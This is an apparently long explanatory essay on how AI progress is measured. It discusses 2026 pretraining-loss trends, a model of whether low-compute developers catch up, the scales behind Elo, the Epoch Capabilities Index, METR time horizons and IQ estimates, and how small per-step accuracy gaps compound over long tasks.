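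Nobody knows where the floor lies for OpenAI's test. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that Pachocki concedes this and expects tiny falls in loss close to the floor to bring very large gains in intelligence. That expectation is a conjecture, but the floor certainly affects how much effective compute a given fall represents. If Hoffmann's exponent applied to OpenAI's code, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would correspond to about 60 times more effective compute with a floor of 0.50, and more than 1,400 times with a floor of 0.65. Overfeed.news reports that Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, so he must think the floor is no higher than that.

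The loss fell much faster in 2026 than before. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times faster. Other ways of fitting the trend give a rate four to ten times faster, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

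The slow rate is an average over an uneven period. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 within about a year. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that it then barely changed for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The pace of 2026 may therefore be partly a return to the earlier one, although a single step between two models is weak evidence of what the earlier pace was.

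In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that the pause occurred because OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Around March 2026 OpenAI released a model, known as Spud, that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, the company could then train several larger models in quick succession, using chips it previously couldn't use well. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time for this. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default until a better explanation appears. If this explanation is correct, the steep stretch is a one-time catch-up and progress should flatten again. Another possible explanation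 is that AI itself is helping with the research, in which case progress should stay steep.

Some of the change could also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord suspects an artefact in the shape of the curve. The blog's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

The pause may be partly due to a change in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o and may not have corrected its figures for the change. If the new tokens are 5 percent longer on average, each is harder to guess, and a model that predicts the text exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be a real improvement. The steep fall in 2026 would remain, provided that OpenAI did not change its tokenizer again.

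Anthropic's figures are a partial check because they come from another company and another test set. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speed-up was smaller. Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, which may partly explain the difference. The speed-up at Anthropic makes it less likely that OpenAI's is only an artefact of its test, and the difference between the two fits the idea that OpenAI had more catching up to do.

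These figures plot loss against time rather than training compute, so they cannot confirm or refute the scaling laws. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes them as evidence that pretraining still brings gains, but would like to see loss plotted against compute instead. Without that graph, outsiders cannot separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Loss also doesn't capture everything that training adds. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's o3 has roughly the same loss as GPT-4o but scores far higher on an index of capability.

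### Whether developers with little compute catch up

Gundlach and colleagues apply Hoffmann's law to a race between a rich developer and a poor, or "meek", one. Both start with a budget of $1,000 per model, which buys about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. The poor developer never spends more than that, while the rich one multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Chips and algorithms improve for both, so that each dollar buys 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times more effective compute every year. After *t* years, the gap in loss between them is

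Δ*L* = *A* (3.92<sup>*t*</sup> *C*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−*α*</sup> − *A* (3.92<sup>*t*</sup> × 3.57<sup>*t*</sup> *C*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−*α*</sup>

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the starting compute, *A* is 1070 and *α* is 0.155. The floor of 1.7 drops out because it is the same for both. At the start the two terms are equal, so there is no gap. Later the second term shrinks faster than the first, and the gap opens. In the end both terms approach zero, and the gap closes again.

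| Years since the start | Rich developer's spending relative to the poor one's | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3.3 (the peak) | 70 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 |

The last row is hypothetical, because the rich developer would be spending more than $100 trillion on one model, roughly the world economy's annual output. Its spending would have to stop growing long before that, so the poor developer would catch up sooner. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.057, the gap peaks later, after about ten years.

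People who only want to use a model have an even easier time. The price of running a model of a given quality has fallen ninefold a year, by the slowest estimate the paper cites. If the price per parameter falls tenfold, a user with a fixed budget can run a model ten times larger. Training a model that size as Hoffmann's team recommends takes about a hundred times more compute, because it also needs ten times more text. The training compute behind the model a user can afford therefore grows with the square of the saving, until the user can afford the best model available.

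Gundlach and colleagues' model is persuasive about loss, but the step from a small gap in loss to a small advantage is harder to defend. They calculate that an ideal observer would need about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap in loss to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5 percent chance of error. They stress that this number grows as the models converge, but it is only 13 tokens when the gap is largest and about 220 after twenty years, which is still less than a page of text. A gap that an ideal observer can detect within a page could matter a great deal to someone who uses the model for millions of pages.

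The model also assumes that both developers train their systems to predict the same fixed body of human text. The paper presenting the model expresses uncertainty about what happens when AI systems learn from their own experience or from data generated by other systems, since they can then acquire skills that no human text contains. The model further assumes that better algorithms help both developers equally and at the same time. Later work on transformers and LSTMs, by some of the same researchers, is evidence against this. If new methods help more at larger scale, the richer developer gains more from each of them, and the gap lasts longer. Secrecy also prolongs the gap, because the poorer developer cannot use a method it has not heard of.

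The paper's own evidence is mixed. On the MMLU-Pro exam, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came much closer to the best models of any price. But when the researchers grouped models by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even widen, and they call the data inconclusive.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide another test. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one called R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 only four months earlier.

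A lag this short fits the prediction that a lead in compute gives little lasting advantage. But DeepSeek was hardly meek in the paper's sense, since the final training run of V3, the model from which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million by its own estimate. US export controls had restricted its access to the most powerful chips, so better methods probably made up for some of the difference in computing power. That agrees with what Kaplan wrote about Claude.

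A follower that stays exactly three months behind the leader can still fall much further behind in ability when the leader speeds up. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for the years before 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by less than 0.006 in three months. At the later rate it fell by 0.039, which would have taken about 21 months at the earlier rate. Comparisons of public models also leave out the leading companies' internal models. The lowest loss on OpenAI's chart belongs to an internal model, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2.

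## How capability is measured, and why the size of a gap depends on the scale

Whether a follower is keeping up with a leader can depend on whether its lag is measured in months or in loss. The choice of scale also matters when someone calls one AI system "twice as capable" as another or says that returns to compute diminish. These claims need a scale on which equal distances represent equal amounts of capability, and researchers have not agreed on one.

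### Rankings, intervals and ratios

An ordinal scale only puts things in order. Places in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the runner who came second lost by a second or a minute. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples make sense. Length, money and temperature in kelvins are measured on ratio scales.

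Calling one system "twice as capable" as another requires a ratio scale, while "diminishing returns" requires at least an interval scale, because it compares the size of one gain with the size of the next. If we only know how systems rank, we can replace every score *x* with *f*(*x*), for any increasing function *f*, without losing information. The table shows this for four invented systems.

| Compute | Score *s* | 10<sup>*s*</sup> | 100<sup>*s*</sup> |
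|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

All three columns rank the systems in the same order, but output grows logarithmically with compute in the first, proportionally in the second, and faster than proportionally in the third. An experimenter who can observe only which system is better cannot choose between the columns.

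If a new method performs as well as an old one that uses ten times more compute, that finding holds on every scale, because it depends only on the two systems being equally good. This is a strong reason to express progress in effective compute.

Smooth rescaling also preserves a sudden change of pace. Let *y*(*t*) be the measured capability at time *t*, and let *f* be the function that converts it to a new scale. The slope on the new scale is *f*′(*y*) × *y*′(*t*). The factor *f*′(*y*) is the same just before and just after the change, so it cancels when we divide one slope by the other, and a sudden doubling of speed is a doubling on any smooth scale. This is true only around the moment of the change, not over the years that follow, and it fails if the scale has a kink at that point.

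### Percentages and win odds

The simplest measure is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. This score has a floor and a ceiling. MMLU, the predecessor of the MMLU-Pro exam, offers four answers per question, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, GPT-3 43.9 and GPT-4 86.4. Two years after GPT-4, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent, a gain of less than 4 points, but there was little room left to improve. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so even a model that made no mistakes could not score much above 93 percent. GPT-4 fell about 7 points short of that ceiling and GPT-4.1 about 3, so the newer model eliminated more than half of the avoidable mistakes.

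Elo ratings have no ceiling of this kind until players approach perfect play. They also convert exactly to a ratio scale. If we define a player's strength as 10<sup>*R*/400</sup>, where *R* is the rating, doubling the strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent, and a strength of zero means losing every game. Felten and his readers disagreed about whether a straight line in Elo is exponential growth. Both descriptions are accurate, because when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially.

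The choice of scale greatly affects the measured returns to compute. In the chess history, each tenfold increase in compute added 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 4. Measured in odds, chess strength therefore follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.6, so returns still diminish, but much less severely than in Elo points. Jones's Hex agents gained about 500 points for each tenfold increase, which multiplies the odds by almost 18. This gives an exponent of 1.25, so Hex shows increasing returns to compute when strength is measured in odds.

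Odds of winning are the natural scale for a game because the aim is to win, but they work less well elsewhere. A program that beats another in 999 of 1,000 coding contests is very reliably better, but its code may run only slightly faster. The odds also depend on how much luck the contest involves, so the same difference in skill produces a more lopsided record in chess than in backgammon.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

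No single benchmark covers the range from the models of 2023 to those of 2026. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a method that psychologists developed for human tests, called item response theory. It assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>)</sup>)

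*C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, *D*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*<sub>b</sub> describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 percent. Apart from the slope *α*<sub>b</sub>, this is the Elo formula with the benchmark as the opponent. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores together. Two models with no benchmark in common can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both.

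The formula is an S-shaped curve called the logistic, and that choice determines which gains count as equal. With a slope of 1, a model gains one unit of capability when its score rises from 50 to 73 percent, and one more when it rises from 73 to 88. Statisticians often use a very similar curve based on the normal distribution, which usually fits test results about as well. It gives different intervals:

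| Rise in score | Gain with the logistic curve | Gain with the normal curve (first step set to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.91 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 95% to 98% | 1 | 0.69 |

Because the ECI combines so many benchmarks, swapping one reasonable curve for another probably changes its details more than its overall trend. Assuming the same curve for every benchmark, apart from position and slope, is a more serious weakness. People also write new benchmarks with the current models in mind. If a benchmark is sensitive only within a narrow band of ability, a small improvement takes models from low scores to high ones. The slope *α*<sub>b</sub> is supposed to correct for this, but how well it does so depends on how well the assumed curve fits.

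The size of a point on the ECI is a convention. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. When Epoch AI introduced the index, it used smaller numbers, and the best models gained about 0.6 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. On the present scale that distance is 12 points. The ECI is at best an interval scale, so a score of 150 against 130 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as a day at 23 degrees Celsius isn't 15 percent hotter than a day at 20.

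### Time horizons

METR measures models in human working time. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, the organisation gives them a large set of tasks that people have also completed, and rates the difficulty of each task by how long people took. The model's chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is then

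*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)</sup>)

where *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the length at which the chance is 50 percent. A horizon of one hour does not mean that the model works for an hour. It may finish in two minutes a task that takes a person sixty.

Time horizon uses the same equation as the ECI, with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty, although its true zero and familiar unit make it look like the ratio scale that the other measures lack. When capability in this sense rises by equal steps, the horizon multiplies by equal factors. The following figures come from two Epoch AI data sets, one of which reproduces METR's horizons up to late 2025.

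| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon | Doublings of horizon since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 5 minutes | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 19 minutes | 1.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 39 minutes | 2.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 91 minutes | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 137 minutes | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 289 minutes | 5.8 |

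A graph of the ECI column suggests steady improvement, while a graph of the horizon in minutes bends sharply upward. These are largely the same progress drawn on two scales. The last column, which is logarithmic, again looks much like the ECI. (The two measures don't agree perfectly. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have equal ECI scores but horizons that differ by a factor of two, although the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to about twenty.)

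Treating minutes as amounts of capability leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.1 had a time horizon of 114 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.5 added 175 minutes less than four months later. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.1. The same update added 5.5 ECI points. Taking the logarithm of the horizon avoids the strange conclusion, and it also fits the idea that the time people need for a task rises roughly exponentially with its difficulty. But employers pay for work by the hour, and minutes are the right unit for someone who wants to know how long a job they can hand over.

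Even on a logarithmic scale, equal steps are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a series of models improved at a constant rate, its horizon would rise quickly through the easy range and then seem to slow down.

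The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would change it.

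Horizons may be shorter in real research than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the horizons that forecasters infer from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that discrepancy may come from converting ECI points into hours, rather than from METR's measurements. But real research is also messier than test tasks with a clear pass or fail. METR added more open-ended tasks in November 2026, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). One task was to design new evaluations for AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

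### The case against any y-axis

Critics of these graphs argued in 2026 that AI capability has no good y-axis. They said a measurement must accurately capture some quantity, and that quantity must be nearly identical to what we care about. Typing speed can be measured accurately, but a novelist who types twice as fast does not write novels that are twice as good. Elo, loss and time horizon have well-defined units, but they measure winning games, predicting text and completing timed tasks. Each changes with general capability along an unknown curve, so we can use them to rank models but not to tell how far apart the models are in capability.

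The argument is convincing for "capability" in general, but it applies less to narrower questions, such as which jobs a model can finish, how often it beats a rival, or what people will pay for it. It also weakens claims on both sides of the debate about superintelligence. If the intervals on a scale are arbitrary, a straight line in ECI does not show that progress is modest, and an exponential curve in time horizon does not show that it is explosive.

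### Whether the measures accelerated

A sudden change in the pace of progress should still appear when the scale changes, and Epoch AI has looked for one three times. Its first analysis used ECI scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to the best score at each date. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, nearly twice as fast. The 90 percent interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. METR's time horizon also began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024.

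The second analysis tested whether this depended on the measure or on the type of curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight types of curve to four measures, using the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures had accelerated: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best description was a pair of lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times faster. Several other accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so the future rate remains uncertain.

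The fourth measure, based on a set of programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not been training them for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration would have been hard to detect. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies can use such checks in reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining that rewards the model for success.

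In the third analysis, with data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The best model in the fit, Claude Fable 5, scored 162 in June 2026.

A kink in the scale could produce the same pattern. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mainly for mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, and they separate models more sharply than the older ones did. METR's task set also joins a group of very short tasks to longer ones. If the later tests are more sensitive, steadily improving models will appear to speed up when they reach them, and the ECI and the time horizon will both show this at about the same time. Their agreement would then not be independent confirmation. However, Fithian's easy stretch should have had the opposite effect on the time horizon. The best models reached 30 minutes in late 2024, just when their horizons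 began to grow faster.

A late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers evidence that the 2024 acceleration came from a change in the models, not from the scale. The acceleration was in OpenAI's models, which then led the field. Anthropic's models did not accelerate that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. If the scale had caused the acceleration, both companies' models should have started improving faster at the same score, but Anthropic's passed the scores at which OpenAI's had accelerated and kept improving at their old rate for months. This makes the measurement explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because each company has released only a few models, and a scale that favours mathematics and coding could still overstate the progress of whichever company trains hardest for them.

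### Capability at the same loss

Loss also has a true zero and a fixed unit, but it measures only the base model, before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares it with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. That version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, as the reference page *Epoch AI* on Hugo Bowne's website points out. Oaoage lists these figures:

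| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, yet they are 15.5 points apart, which is more than a year of progress at the public ECI's recent rate. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so loss does not even rank these models in order of capability.

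Four OpenAI models cannot show how large this effect is in general. Ivanov tried to estimate it in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The models had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text published after its training data ended, corrected for differences in tokenizers, and fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss. The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation.

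At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. When base models were equally good, scores thus rose 52 percent as fast as at the frontier (interval 35 to 75 percent). The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other text, which partly addresses the concern that OpenAI's figures come only from code.

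The release date in this formula stands for everything that changed over those 18 months apart from the base models' predictions, including more reinforcement learning, longer thinking at run time, and perhaps more practice on benchmark-style questions. Nineteen models are a small sample, and Ivanov doubts whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Still, the result suggests that a forecast based on pretraining loss alone could miss around half of the progress.

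Companies can also change a model's loss without changing what the model can do. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable.

In 2026 the two kinds of measure diverged over time as well. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in February, while the ECI and METR's index, the MCI, stayed on their earlier trends. In a December 5 note, METR researchers proposed that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll. For example, suppose a new model predicts text much better than its predecessor, but the predecessor gains more from extra reasoning. The new model might be far ahead when both answer immediately but only slightly ahead when both can reason at length. Loss would then improve sharply, while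 benchmark scores would not. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note went through less review than its usual reports.

### IQ points per tenfold increase in compute

Another proposal from 2026 uses IQ, the scale on which people most often compare minds. It treats intelligence as the logarithm of effective compute and estimates that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range from 25 to 100.

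The estimate compares the widths of two curves. Scores on a typical benchmark take about a year to rise from near-complete failure to near-complete success, say from 10 to 90 percent. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that rise takes about one order of magnitude of compute. Psychologists can also plot people's chances of solving a test question against their IQ. For a typical question, the chance rises from 10 to 90 percent over about 50 IQ points. Because both curves have the same S shape, the estimate equates one order of magnitude of compute with about 50 IQ points.

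The consequences seem to favour the sceptics. An IQ of 1000 is 900 points above the human average, so reaching it would take 18 orders of magnitude more effective compute (9 to 36 over the stated range). Under the same proposal, better chips could supply about five of these before reaching a physical limit on heat, and better algorithms another five, though the second figure is a guess. The remaining eight would have to come from using vastly more chips and electricity.

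But the width of a benchmark's curve depends partly on how its writers choose questions. They avoid questions that models already answer, and they mix easy and hard ones so that the test stays useful for longer. A mixed benchmark rises more slowly than any one of its questions, so comparing it with a single IQ question understates the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. The estimate also depends on how fast compute is assumed to grow. If training compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms added the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, effective compute would grow 30-fold a year. The benchmark's rise would then span 1.5 orders of magnitude, and each tenfold increase would add about 34 points instead of 50.

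More direct evidence comes from the TrackingAI project, which gave AI models an IQ test whose questions were not online. The best scores rose by about 15 to 20 points a year between 2024 and 2026. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that is 15 to 20 points per order of magnitude, which is below the stated range. The proposal treats this as a lower bound because AI systems find some questions on a human test much easier than people do and others much harder, which spreads their progress over a longer time. That may be right, but such unevenness also casts doubt on using a single number to measure their ability.

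The extrapolation goes far beyond anything that psychologists have measured. IQ is usually defined by a person's place in the population, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 740 reaches an IQ of 145, which is three standard deviations above average. One in a billion reaches 190, or around eight people alive. An IQ of 1000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, where there are no people to define the scale. Scales built from individual questions can extend further in principle, but they match the usual scale only from about 70 to 145. The link to compute is uncertain even within that range. People's brains do not differ tenfold in size or energy use, so most of the difference between an IQ of 100 and one of 150 isn't raw compute.

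Taken at face value, the estimate implies a large gap between the sceptic's two machines. A million times more compute would add 300 IQ points, more than three times the 90-point range between 55 and 145 that includes nearly all people. Even at the 15 to 20 points of the direct test, the gap would be 90 to 120 points, as much as that whole range or slightly more. The same difference in IQ also matters more for some tasks than for others. Two people who are 30 points apart may stack shelves equally well, while only one of them can follow a proof in advanced mathematics.

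## How small differences in ability become large differences in results

Suppose one model gets 99 percent of simple steps right and another gets 99.9 percent. They would score almost the same on a test made up of single steps. On a job of 500 steps that must all be right, the first model would succeed less than once in a hundred attempts and the second about six times in ten. A small gap in performance can therefore become a large gap in results. This can also happen in contests, because a slightly better competitor may take most of the prize. Some writers see the same pattern in the evolution of the human brain.

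### Accuracy per step and the length of a task

Let *p* be the chance that a model gets one step right. Assume that *p* is the same at every step, that success at one step doesn't depend on the others, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. The model's chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the longest task that it completes with probability *s*, we set *p*<sup>*n*</sup> equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides:

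*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | With 80% probability | With 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Each row has one tenth the error rate of the row above and a task length about ten times greater. When *p* is close to 1, ln *p* almost equals −(1 − *p*), so the task length at 50 percent success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the length, whether accuracy rises from 98 to 99 percent or from 99.98 to 99.99 percent.

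Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress seem slower than it is. If the length of the tasks a model could finish doubled every year, from 50 steps to 100, 200 and then 400, its accuracy per step might rise from 98.6 percent to 99.3, 99.65 and then 99.83, and a graph of that accuracy would flatten out. They add that employers often pay for time, so the length of the tasks a model can finish may be a better guide to its economic value than its accuracy on short ones.

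Compute still has diminishing returns under this formula, even though the formula removes the ceiling at 100 percent. If the error rate falls as a power law in compute, the length of tasks a model can complete rises as a power law with the same exponent. With an exponent of 0.155, borrowed from Hoffmann's law for the loss, a million times the compute would let a model complete tasks only 8.5 times longer. With an exponent of 0.5, the tasks could be a thousand times longer.

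### Experiments with a running sum

To see how models behave on long tasks, Sinha and colleagues designed one that needs almost no skill. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. The researchers supplied both the plan and the knowledge, so a model could fail only by making a mistake in carrying out the plan.

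The researchers tested two families of open-weight models, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Even the best one, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. That is surprising, since the task requires none of the extra knowledge that larger models have. But each family had at most four sizes, which the researchers considered too few to fit a scaling law.

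A constant accuracy of 99 percent would have given 69 steps instead of fewer than 15. The formula fails here because the models became less accurate as the conversation went on. The growing amount of text and the mistakes in it were both possible causes. Sinha and colleagues separated them by rewriting the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the rewritten history contained no errors, but models of every size made more new errors as the share of earlier errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

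The effect also appears in tasks other than sums. The researchers examined records of failed attempts on three more realistic tests, in which AI agents searched for information, shopped online or did simulated household chores. They estimated that between 20 and 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning, although which step in such a task was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

Reasoning made a large difference. Qwen3 models that wrote out their working before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because their working didn't refer back to those answers. Telling models to recheck their totals was much less effective. The Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and the Qwen models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

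In the last experiment, the models received a whole list of words at once. The researchers looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not manage more than six words. The reasoning models did far better, and the formula gives the accuracy per step that their results imply:

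| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The first two models differ by 0.04 percentage points per step, yet GPT-5 can handle a list five times as long.

Adding up 2,000 numbers is a rather artificial long task, because several people could split the list. METR wouldn't count it as long for this reason. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

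### Ord's constant failure rate

In a 2025 essay, Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data. He measured a task in minutes of human working time instead of steps, and proposed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

*P* = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

where *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The agent completes half of the tasks of length *h*, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long.

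This model also predicts how long a task can be if the user needs more reliability. The 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours should complete tasks of just under four hours 80 percent of the time, and tasks of about ten minutes 99 percent of the time. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

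### The latest time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR recalculated its figures in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, so they differ from the older figures used in the comparison with the ECI. The last row of the table comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the other rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

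| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

According to the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. That month, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached half that, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low.

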